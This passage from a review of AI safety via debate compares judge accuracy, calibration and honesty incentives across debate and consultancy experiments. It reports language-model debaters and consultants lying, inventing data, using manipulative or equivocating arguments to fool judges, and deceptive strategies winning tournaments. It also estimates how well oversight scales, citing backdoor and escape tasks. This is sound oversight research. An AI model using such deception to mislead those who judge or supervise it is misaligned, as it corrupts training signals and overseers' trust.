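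Khan and colleagues suggest that optimisation helped consultants more with wrong answers because RLHF had already made the models good advocates for right ones. The judge's tendency to agree with the consultant also contributed. Arnesen and colleagues found that an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time before they had trained the consultant. After they fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts to remove this bias, its accuracy under consultancy stayed flat as the consultant improved.

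In Khan and colleagues' transcripts, weaker debaters were more likely to make up quotes, and stronger ones used longer quotes that the software could verify. Part of the rise in accuracy therefore probably comes from comparing debaters who couldn't quote a story properly with debaters who could. That gain ends once every debater quotes accurately. Arnesen and colleagues call the trend in the same data ambiguous among the GPT-4-level debaters.

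Their own experiment replaced best-of-N with training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, then had it debate itself. At each turn the model wrote two versions of its speech, and software played each version through to the end of the debate. Each version's score was the judge's final confidence in the side the model was arguing, and training shifted the model towards the higher-scoring version.

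The starting model won 31% of its debates against the other versions saved during training, and the final model won 67%. By the Elo formula, that puts them about 260 points apart, so the final model should win about 82% of debates between the two. It won 82.5%. Over the same period, the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge had never trained on these debaters' speeches, and the debaters' training never rewarded accuracy.

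Arnesen and colleagues also wanted to know which part of debate produced the benefit, so they compared it with stronger forms of consultancy:

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Consultants for each answer in separate transcripts, with the judge's two scores averaged | 72% |
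| Double consultancy | Consultants for each answer side by side, neither seeing the other's speeches | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Most of debate's nine-point lead in judge accuracy over single consultancy disappeared in double consultancy, where the judge reads a case for each answer. But accuracy did not rise with the consultant's skill in either form of consultancy, so the upward trend still seemed to be specific to debate.

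The group's preliminary results had been less favourable. Sixteen debaters of varying strength gave one speech each. Judge accuracy rose noisily with debater strength, but it rose almost identically in double consultancy, so the rise was not specific to debate. This did not surprise the researchers, who expected the value of debate to appear in longer exchanges, where debaters can reply to each other.

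The later experiment only partly confirmed this. Debaters now had two turns, and accuracy rose only under debate. But judges were just as accurate when they read one-turn debates, so rebuttal does not seem to have caused the rise. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that having an opponent during training discouraged tricks such as unsupported claims, which look worse next to well-supported ones.

Their data on how the models changed fit this explanation. By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultants quoted 70% less, although that drop was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated material from their first. The debaters' tactics also worked on a judge they had not trained against. Their win rates with an ordinary GPT-4o judge correlated at 0.98 with their win rates with the training judge,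 compared with 0.51 for the consultants.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, varied the debaters' instructions and kept the underlying model fixed. They started with 35 short strategy prompts in seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, they held a tournament on QuALITY questions, dropped the weaker half of the prompts, and had a language model write new variants of the rest. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model and ten questions, the strategies' Elo ratings correlated at 0.892 with judge accuracy on new questions.

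That is a high correlation, but it overstates the trend among competent debaters. One of the seven families was "inept persuasion", in which the researchers kept the worst strategies and discarded the best. Including debaters designed to be bad widens the range of debater strength and makes almost any correlation look stronger. Ten test questions also give a very coarse measure of accuracy.

In a different run, with 100 questions, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The deceptive strategies had started from prompts such as "You invent data". Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't optimise for persuasion alone, because doing so can encourage deception.

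### Tasks where the judge sees everything

The trend mostly disappears outside hidden-text tasks. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues paired five debaters in 512 one-turn debates judged by Gemini Pro 1.5. The debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four drafts. On the hidden-text tasks, stronger debaters had higher ratings and led to somewhat more accurate verdicts. On the closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together and accuracy changed little. Choosing the best of four drafts raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating, though it had done little for judge accuracy.

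Kenton and colleagues still see the overall result as weakly positive, though they write that "one may have hoped to see a stronger effect on judge accuracy". They doubt that the trend found by Khan and colleagues holds reliably on tasks other than QuALITY.

Accuracy did not rise with Elo rating in the grade-school maths experiment either. The seven debaters differed widely in ability, so too little variation among them is unlikely to explain the result.

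Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on the debaters when the debaters have a text that the judge can't see. The way researchers calculate ratings supports this. If a judge ignored the speeches and answered every question from its own knowledge, each debater would win exactly half of its debates, because debaters swap sides. All the ratings would then be equal, and accuracy would be the same whoever was debating. A judge who listened a little would produce small rating differences and a nearly flat slope, which is roughly what the closed tasks show.

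A perfect judge would also produce a flat slope. If the judge always sided with the truth, each debater would win exactly the half of its debates in which it had the right answer. A flat slope is therefore a bad sign only when accuracy is well below what it could be, so it's always worth looking at the level of accuracy as well as the slope.

### Varying the judge as well as the debaters

A supervisor also needs to know how accuracy depends on the gap in ability between judge and debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested this by using each of 13 models as both judge and debater, in every combination. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater, with the debaters scoring when the judge picked the wrong answer.

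On TruthfulQA, a model's judging rating rose with its general ability, while its debating rating stayed flat. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, but both ratings were mostly flat on BoolQ. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests a competent judge could remain effective against very persuasive debaters.

The results are less promising for anyone hoping that stronger debaters will make up for weak judges. A flat debating rating means that judges made about as many mistakes with strong debaters as with weak ones. Debate did become more accurate in these experiments when the judge improved. The samples were small, with 20 questions for each task.

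Engels and colleagues also used their results to estimate how well oversight would work across larger gaps in ability. They considered a chain in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Three steps that each succeed 90% of the time give 73% overall. They estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time with the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first judge and the final system. The rate falls towards 50% as the gap grows.

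Debate's 51.7% was the best figure among the four kinds of oversight studied, ahead of a social deduction game (13.5%), finding backdoors in code (10.0%) and a simulated escape attempt (9.4%). But guessing almost never succeeds in the other three, whereas a judge who tosses a coin gets 50% in a two-answer debate, so debate's result is hardly better than no oversight.

The estimate is also an extrapolation. The models in the experiment spanned only 274 points of general ability, so nobody observed a 400-point gap, and the calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. Engels and colleagues' own theory gives a reason to doubt this. In their model, skill at a task stays flat until general ability passes some threshold, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model has mastered the task. They saw this in a simple counting game, where performance stopped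 improving once models had found the winning strategy. Skill at debate could level off too, and a slope measured on the rising part would not show where.

### How far a slope can be extended

The argument needs a lot of extrapolation. Arnesen and colleagues gained four points of accuracy over about 260 Elo points. If the relationship stayed linear, raising a judge from 77% to 97% would require debaters about 1,300 Elo points stronger. Such a debater would lose to the current one about once in 1,800 debates. Nobody has tested anything close to that range, and the relationship can't stay linear forever because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

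The experiments also rarely test the case debate is meant for, in which the debaters are more capable than the judge. Radhakrishnan used versions of Claude 2 in both roles. Khan and colleagues' strongest debaters and their main judge were both GPT-4-Turbo. Kenton and colleagues' main judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, was at least as capable as all of its debaters. Arnesen and colleagues used a GPT-4-level judge for debates by an 8-billion-parameter model. In most of these studies, the debaters' only advantage was that they had read the story.

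There are exceptions. Khan and colleagues' weaker judges still benefited from stronger debaters when they judged debates between GPT-4-Turbo models, and Kenton and colleagues got roughly similar results when they repeated their ratings with the weaker Gemini Pro 1.0 as judge. But accuracy rose most clearly on tasks where the judge couldn't see the story and a debater could win by finding the right passage. A trend on those tasks is decent evidence that better debaters find and present evidence better, and much weaker evidence that a judge can follow arguments it could never have produced itself.

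Proponents can reply that current models are too weak to make good use of rebuttal, and that accuracy on reasoning tasks will rise with debater strength once they improve. Radhakrishnan gave this explanation for the flat result of 2023, and later results on the same kind of questions partly support it. But the reply weakens the case for using the trend as a test. The trend was supposed to let researchers judge debate before they had the models it was designed for. If a rising trend counts in favour of debate and a flat one only means that the models aren't ready, then no experiment with current models can count against debate.

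A fairer test would keep a weak judge fixed, use tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge, and train debaters until they were clearly more capable than the judge. Researchers would plot judge accuracy throughout training for both debate and double consultancy. Kenton and colleagues trained a model under a deliberately weakened judge in 2026, but they were mainly interested in how well the trained model itself solved problems. If accuracy rose in the fairer test, that would be much better evidence than any slope so far. A fall would matter even more, since it would mean that debaters had learned to win by misleading the judge, a possibility that a rising slope at lower levels of skill can't rule out.

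## Calibration as the test: whether the judge's confidence can be trusted

Accuracy and its trend depend only on whether each verdict is right or wrong, but a judge is usually more sure of some verdicts than others. Suppose two judges, Carol and Dave, are each right on 70% of questions. Carol always says she is 70% sure of her verdict, and Dave always says he is 95% sure. A study that counted only correct verdicts would rate them equally. But anyone who trusted Dave's stated confidence would expect about one mistake in every twenty verdicts, when he actually makes about six.

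Carol is calibrated because her confidence matches her results, while Dave is overconfident. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael named calibration as a goal of debate because it lets a judge avoid serious mistakes on questions that people couldn't otherwise judge.

### Two ways to score confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy directly. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by stated confidence, often ten percentage points wide. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts. With n_b verdicts in bin b and N in total:

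ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

All of Carol's verdicts fall into one bin, where her confidence and her accuracy are both 70%, so her ECE is 0. Dave's is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Carol scores 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21, and the same calculation gives Dave 0.27. A judge who guessed and always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than Dave's score even though Dave is right 70% of the time.

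### When confidence becomes the reward

Calibration matters in training because the judge's stated probability can be the reward itself, in which case the judge's degree of confidence directly affects what the debaters learn. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters this way. They also tried the logarithm of the confidence and the log-odds as rewards, but debaters trained on the unmodified probability narrowly beat those trained on either alternative.

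Suppose two drafts of a speech are identical except that one includes a stirring paragraph with little evidence. The paragraph raises a calibrated judge's confidence in the speaker's answer from 55% to 60%, and an overconfident judge's from 55% to 95%. If the model's reward is the judge's confidence, the paragraph earns it an extra 0.05 from the calibrated judge and 0.40 from the overconfident one, so the overconfident judge gives the model eight times the incentive to use empty persuasion.

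Overconfidence doesn't always favour liars, though. Averaged over all questions, an honest debater facing a liar would score 0.68 with Dave and only 0.58 with Carol, so Dave rewards honesty more strongly. The harm comes on the 30% of questions he gets wrong, where the liar scores 0.95 with him and would score 0.70 with Carol. A debater that can recognise those questions learns that lying to Dave on them is almost certain to work.

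Arnesen and colleagues trained their own judge partly for this reason. When they asked an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo for probabilities, its answers were overconfident and bunched near 0% and 100%. Such a judge also gives almost the same reward to a good speech and a very good one, so the debater has little to learn from. They therefore fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts and took its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to each debater's name, instead of asking it for a number. The new judge was more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts.

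A calibrated judge can also show which questions debate has failed to settle. Michael and colleagues expect that on some questions both sides' best arguments will be too complicated for the judge to follow. They point to earlier OpenAI debates about physics problems, in which a dishonest debater could make a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. If the judge answers 50% in such a case, neither side gains and the model doesn't learn a falsehood. As a fallback, they suggest deciding a debate only when one side has positively proved its case. This is safer but less powerful than the 2018 proposal, in which an opponent's failure to refute a claim was evidence for it.

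### Judges who start without an opinion

Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people did the debating, and they measured calibration as well as accuracy. Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. For comparison, some sessions used GPT-4 as the debater or consultant, always with a human judge.

| Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | ECE of final verdicts |
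|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

Judges were more accurate with human debate than with human consultancy (p = 0.04), and their accuracy with GPT-4 debate and GPT-4 consultancy fell in between. When arguing for the wrong answer, skilled human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

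The calibration gap between human debate and human consultancy points the same way, but some of it could be noise. If 96 verdicts are spread evenly over five bins, each bin holds about 19, and the share correct in a bin that size can easily be eight points off by luck. Even perfectly calibrated judges would therefore have an ECE above zero, and the smaller consultancy sample would inflate consultancy's ECE more. The comparison also has other problems, since debates began in February 2023 and the consultancy protocol was developed only in June, with a somewhat different group of debaters.

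The judges' scores show the effect of poor calibration more clearly. Under the study's logarithmic scoring rule, a judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges in human consultancy averaged −1.24, and the penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 of that. If they had always put 74% on their chosen answer, matching their accuracy, they would have scored −0.83 before the penalty. They were accurate enough to beat −1 but lost that advantage by being overconfident. Judges averaged better than −1 only in human debate, where they scored −0.89.

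Judges were still overconfident after debate when they were most certain. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. When their confidence was below 90%, they tended to be underconfident after debate and overconfident after consultancy. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could respond to the argument that had just persuaded them.

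Khan and colleagues found that human judges were much better calibrated and, if anything, underconfident after a debate. Judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Overall accuracy was 88%, which implies that judges were right on about 77% of the remaining questions, even though their confidence on each was below 75%. Debate also beat consultancy at every confidence threshold.

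A GPT-4-Turbo judge reading the same transcripts was overconfident under every protocol. In some cases it reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, yet was still more than 98% sure. One of each pair of contradictory verdicts has to be wrong, so on those debates it was right only half the time. Khan and colleagues thought that the base version of GPT-4, before fine-tuning as an assistant, would give better probabilities, but it always chose whichever answer came first.

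### Judges who already hold a view

The judges in those experiments had no reason to favour either answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people do have reasons to favour one. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again.

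Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after consultancy. Their Brier scores were 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate's advantage in accuracy was 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

Better accuracy explains only part of the gap in Brier scores between debate and consultancy. Judges who were right 60% of the time and always said 60% would score 0.24, while judges who were right 70% of the time and always said 70% would score 0.21. That accounts for 0.03 of the 0.10 gap, and the rest comes from how well judges' confidence tracked whether they were right. Consultancy judges did worse than if they had said 50% every time. Debate judges did better than that, but still slightly worse than if they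 had said 70% every time. Rahman and colleagues found overconfidence under both protocols, mostly when judges' confidence was above 80%.

Consultancy made judges more confident even when they stayed wrong. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% under consultancy and 9.9% under debate (p < 0.05). Mainstream judges also abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions. Sceptics changed their answers similarly under both protocols, so the evidence for debate comes largely from one of the two groups. The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so they are weaker evidence than sessions with 896 separate judges.

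Carro and colleagues, whose human judges became more accurate after debate, found a similar pattern in confidence. The judges' average confidence rose under both protocols:

| Protocol | Confidence before and after | Accuracy before and after | Gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 58% → 68% | 41% → 58% | 17 → 10 points |
| Consultancy | 57% → 73% | 51% → 49% | 6 → 25 points |

Debate narrowed the gap between how sure people were and how often they were right, and consultancy widened it fourfold. When judges then discussed a debate with each other, their confidence rose again, from 66% to 71%, but their accuracy did not improve.

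Judges' confidence after a debate still carried some information. Accuracy was 61.3% across all verdicts and 75.0% among the 27.6% of verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, though even these verdicts were overconfident. Weighting votes by confidence hardly helped, raising the accuracy of three-person groups from 62.5% under ordinary majority voting to 65.3%, a difference of two groups out of 72.

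The least encouraging result comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 369 people each judged one debate about who committed the crime in a detective story and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. In most of the debates, one side argued manipulatively. Accuracy did not rise with confidence, and the 107 judges who chose 6 or 7 were right less than half the time. In the manipulated debates, each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of having sided with the manipulative debater, although this result was barely significant (p = 0.048).

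The choice of stories may explain some of this. For each one, Liu and colleagues used the innocent character whom the most readers had blamed as the false suspect. A puzzle with an obvious but wrong suspect tends to produce confident mistakes. Accuracy also ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another, so with only four stories, one or two could drive the result. The result still undermines the practice of trusting only confident verdicts, since in this experiment they were no more accurate than the full set.

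These three studies also asked about confidence in a way that makes calibration hard to measure exactly. A rating from 1 to 7 isn't a probability, and neither is every answer on a scale from 0 to 100. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, a group of judges reported less than 40% confidence in their own answer to a true-or-false question. That makes no sense as a probability, because the other answer would then be more likely. These judges were probably reporting how strongly they felt. The problem affects comparisons between protocols less than it affects the absolute figures.

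### Calibrated and useless

Calibration cannot replace accuracy as the test of debate. Suppose a judge chooses between two answers, and the first is right on half the questions. A judge who learns nothing from any debate, always gives the first answer a 50% chance of being right, and tosses a coin for the verdict is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0, but is useless as a supervisor.

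Something similar happened in the study by Michael and colleagues. When they counted the probabilities judges gave at every turn instead of only at the end, GPT-4 debates had the lowest ECE of the four protocols. The judges had learned little from the debaters and reported low confidence, with many probabilities between 50% and 60%, which probably explains the low ECE.

Calibration therefore needs a companion measure of how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score contains both. Take the probability the judge puts on the first answer, and group together the questions where that probability is the same. When the first answer is right half the time overall:

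Brier score = 0.25 + miscalibration − separation

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the first answer was right in that group. Separation is the average squared gap between how often it was right and 50%. Add one more judge, Erin, who is 90% sure on half the questions and 50% sure on the other half, and whose accuracy matches her confidence each time:

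| Judge | Accuracy | Miscalibration | Separation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, always 50% sure | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Dave, always 95% sure | 70% | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Carol, always 70% sure | 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Erin, 90% or 50% sure | 70% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Carol and Erin are equally accurate and both perfectly calibrated, but Erin is far more useful. A developer could train on the half of her verdicts that are 90% reliable and discard the rest, whereas Carol gives no indication of which verdicts to discard. Accuracy and ECE are the same for both judges, but their Brier scores differ. The method Khan and colleagues used would also show the difference, because it reports accuracy among the verdicts above a confidence threshold along with the share of questions kept.

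Like accuracy, calibration measured before training may not hold afterward. If dishonest debaters learn to argue in ways that used to distinguish honest ones, Erin's 90% verdicts will be right less often, and nobody will see the change on questions without known answers. Michael and colleagues therefore want people to keep judging new debates throughout training, so that developers can correct a model judge as the debaters improve.

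## Incentives as the test: whether honesty is the winning strategy

Accuracy, its trend and calibration all describe the judge. A developer who uses debate for training cares more about the debater, which learns to do whatever wins. If the judge sides with the honest debater 60% of the time on every question, its verdicts are a poor guide to whether a bridge is safe, but rewards based on them still push the model towards the truth.

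On this view, the measure of success is the honesty margin, which is the win rate from arguing for the true answer minus the win rate from arguing for the false one. For the judge above, it is 60% minus 40%, or 20 percentage points. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a game in which honesty is the best move, so it makes sense to test whether that holds.

### Searching for a lie that wins

This measure dates back to the 2018 digit experiment, so proponents did not invent it to explain away weak results. In that experiment, Irving and colleagues made one debater honest and the other a liar, and reported how often the honest one won. They reasoned that if the honest debater beat every possible liar, a debater trained to play optimally would become honest. They fixed the roles only for the experiment, since the game never forces anyone to lie. But their abstract describes the same results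 as an improvement in the judge's accuracy, so the accuracy measure is just as old.

In February 2020, two years before the first null results with language, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described in *Writeup* half a year of debates between people at OpenAI. They had planned to show transcripts to crowd workers and compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines, their accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of a right or wrong answer. Later studies used much the same baselines and called them direct question answering and consultancy.

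The team dropped this plan, partly because debates failed even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. They decided that honesty needed a "fundamental, systematic advantage", and set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts with at most ten minutes per debate. Checking this target was also much faster than running statistical comparisons.

The team looked for lies that could win debates. One person defended the right answer to a tricky physics problem, and another defended a wrong answer by any means available. When the liar won, the team worked out why, changed the rules and tried again. Once a set of rules held up, they planned to test it with harder questions, more debates, outside testers and a bounty. They would then have either rules that no liar had beaten or a lie that reliably won. Such a lie would be a warning that a superhuman system could learn to win the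 same way.

In one debate, the liar argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The argument uses "the iceberg" to mean both the remaining ice and the ice and air together. The remaining ice does displace more water, but the water level depends on the total displacement of ice and air, which does not change. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the liar could switch to the meaning that made that step true.

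The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made a claim, before it knew which step would be attacked. The copy has to pick one meaning of "the iceberg", and the honest debater then attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If the copy gives different answers on different tries, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

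Barnes and colleagues also required the judge to prefer honesty more than half the time against every dishonest strategy. When this holds, rulings on debates where both sides lie don't affect optimal play, so the team told judges to assume that one side was honest. They had not settled how this assumption would affect the training of real models. Later experiments suggest that it could cause problems when neither debater knows the right answer, since neither can then gain by switching to it. In Elasky and Nakasako's coding tasks, the judge was right only 11% of the time after a debate in which neither debater had a working solution.

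In December 2020, *Debate update* reported that its rules could not stop a debater from lying with a long argument whose error neither debater can find. It also reported that rewarding wins can encourage dishonesty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the liar says 99.99%. Whenever the claim is true, the liar's figure looks better, so the liar wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. With a logarithmic score, for example, the honest debater averages −0.10 and the liar −0.18, because the liar scores very badly in the 2% of cases where the claim is false.

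Kenton and colleagues gave incentives the same priority when they discussed the limits of their 2024 results. They wrote that "what we actually care about are the safety properties of the optima/equilibria" that training would produce. In their view, win rates and the advantage of arguing for correct answers give little evidence about debate as a training method when they are measured by prompting. An honesty margin measured on untrained debaters is therefore limited evidence of whether training would favor honesty.

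### Scoring the agent instead of the judge

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues built a benchmark around incentives. They begin with a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school maths questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge under OpenTrust would be right just as often without providing any supervision. A model that lied on every question would earn the same reward as an honest one.

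Their alternative is to run a protocol twice on each question, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Each time, the judge states the probability that the AI's answer is right. With p_true and p_false for the two probabilities, the agent score difference (ASD) is:

ASD = log p_true − log p_false

If the judge gives an honest agent's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying agent's answer 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add to 1, because they come from separate conversations. Under OpenTrust both equal 1, so the ASD is 0. In a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript in both runs, so p_false is always 1 − p_true and the ASD carries the same information as the judge's confidence in the true answer.

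The measure also applies to setups without debate. In a baseline called Propaganda, which stands in for RLHF, the judge reads one argument for one answer and says how likely that answer is to be right. In NaiveJudge, the judge gives its probabilities without hearing from the agent, and the agent gets a higher reward when the judge agrees with it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compare NaiveJudge to supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce its supervisor's answers.

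They tried these protocols on 100 grade-school maths questions, with GPT-4o mini as the only judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written a plausible wrong solution to each question. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. To avoid infinite values, the reported results use a version of the ASD based on Brier scores, which has a maximum of 2:

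| Protocol | Average ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| NaiveJudge | 1.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate gave the strongest incentive to be honest. Neither the number of turns nor whether the debaters spoke simultaneously or in sequence made a significant difference. Hearing one argument was no better than hearing none.

Consultancy did far worse than Propaganda, although the main difference in design is that the judge can ask the consultant questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation makes the judge easier to manipulate. That may be right, but the agents' instructions also differed. The consultants' prompt said it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, while Propaganda agents received the debaters' prompt, which told them to look for a plausible reading of the question that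 would make their answer right.

In debate, agents with a higher expected score, which the researchers use as a measure of capability, also had a higher ASD. Part of this relationship comes from how the two figures are calculated. Both use the same judge probabilities, so both rise when the judge becomes more confident in right answers.

The benchmark also depends on current models being willing to lie on request, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume models can simulate dishonest behaviour reasonably well. If a model prompted to lie argues less skilfully than one rewarded for lying in training, the benchmark makes honesty look like a safer strategy than it is.

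### The Elo advantage of the true answer

The debate tournaments provide another estimate of the honesty margin. Khan and colleagues gave each debater two Elo ratings, one for arguing for the true answer and one for arguing for the false one. Models had higher ratings when they argued for the true answer, and the gap was wider for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that telling the truth is easier than lying on questions about hidden stories, as Irving and colleagues had assumed.

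When Kenton and colleagues repeated the analysis with five debaters and more tasks, all five had higher ratings when arguing the true side. The gap grew slightly with debater strength on the tasks with a hidden text, but showed no clear trend on the closed tasks.

The rating gap between honest and dishonest debaters is closely related to judge accuracy. When a model debates a copy of itself, one copy tells the truth and the other lies, so the gap between their ratings predicts how often the judge will be right. In the standard Elo formula, a gap of 70 points predicts 60% accuracy, and a gap of 200 points predicts 76%, which is what Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo judge reached with strong debaters. A widening gap and rising accuracy are therefore almost the same finding, although Khan and colleagues measured them on different questions.

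### Why the average margin follows accuracy

The link is exact when the reward is a plain win or loss. Let *h* be the share of the time that the judge sides with an agent arguing for the true answer, and *l* the share for an agent arguing for the false one. The experimenter assigns the true answer half the time. When the agent argues for the truth, the judge is right with probability *h*. When it argues for the false answer, the judge is right only by rejecting it, which has probability 1 − *l*. Averaging the two gives:

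accuracy = (h + 1 − l) / 2 = (1 + h − l) / 2

The derivation is this reference's own arithmetic. Since *h* − *l* is the honesty margin, the margin is always twice the accuracy minus 1. Some invented figures show how this works in each protocol:

| Protocol | h | l | Honesty margin | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 75% | 25% | 50 points | 75% |
| Assigned consultancy | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 70% |
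| Direct question answering | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 70% |

In debate, exactly one side wins, so *h* and *l* add up to 100%. In direct question answering, nobody argues, and an agent wins if its answer matches the one the judge has already reached. If the judge is right 70% of the time, an agent giving the true answer wins 70% of the time, and an agent giving the false answer wins 30% of the time.

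So a protocol that does not beat direct question answering on average accuracy does not beat it on the average honesty margin either. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged the closed tasks more accurately alone than after a debate, which means the average incentive to be honest was also stronger when they judged alone. Proponents of debate can't answer these results by pointing to average incentives instead of accuracy.

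Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong basis for comparing debate with consultancy. When agents are randomly assigned an answer and rewarded only for winning or losing, judge accuracy and the incentive to be honest rank the two protocols identically. Their objection is stronger when the reward depends on the judge's confidence or when the agent chooses its own answer.

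Rewarding an agent with the judge's confidence can give it an incentive to be honest even when rewarding it for winning doesn't. Suppose that in consultancy the judge puts 90% on the agent's answer when the agent argues for the truth and 60% when it lies. The judge accepts the answer both times, so it is right in only one of the two cases, and the agent wins as often by lying as by being honest. An agent rewarded with the judge's confidence still gets a higher reward for honesty.

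The logarithmic ASD can also rank two protocols in the opposite order from the judge's average probability on the truth. A more suspicious judge might put 40% on a true answer and 15% on a false one. On average, this judge puts 62.5% on the truth, compared with 65% for the judge who gave 90% and 60%. But the suspicious judge's ASD is 0.98, compared with 0.41, because the logarithmic ASD depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, not on their difference.

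The Brier version is simpler. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' formula for it reduces to 2 × (p_true − p_false), so it still follows the judge's average probability on the true answer, but not the share of correct verdicts. If the experiment used the formula as written, GPT-4o mini put an average of 84% to 86% on the true answer after debates, compared with 81% when it judged alone. That gain of three to five points, on 100 easy maths questions with one judge, is about the size of the accuracy gains that disappointed people in other experiments.

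When the agent chooses its own answer, accuracy no longer tracks the incentive to be honest at all. If the agent picks the true answer with probability *q*, accuracy is *q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *l*). Under OpenTrust, *h* and *l* are both 100%, so accuracy equals *q*, however weak that incentive is.

Something close to this happened in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. They could still do well by agreeing, because the consultant usually chose the right answer. In open debate, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but rejected more of the right ones. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy, but open debate was less likely to reward wrong answers. The models' wrong choices probably fell on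 harder questions, so this isn't a clean measure of the honesty margin, but accuracy and incentives did favour different protocols.

### When an average hides a winning lie

Even with random assignment and plain wins, average accuracy can mislead about what a model will learn. Suppose two protocols are tested on the same ten questions. Under Protocol X, the judge sides with the truth 60% of the time on each question. Under Protocol Y, the judge always sides with the truth on seven questions but only 10% of the time on the other three.

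| | Protocol X | Protocol Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average judge accuracy | 60% | 73% |
| Average honesty margin | 20 points | 46 points |
| Smallest honesty margin on any question | 20 points | −80 points |
| Questions on which honesty pays | 10 | 7 |
| Right answers from a model that learns what wins on each question | 10 | 7 |

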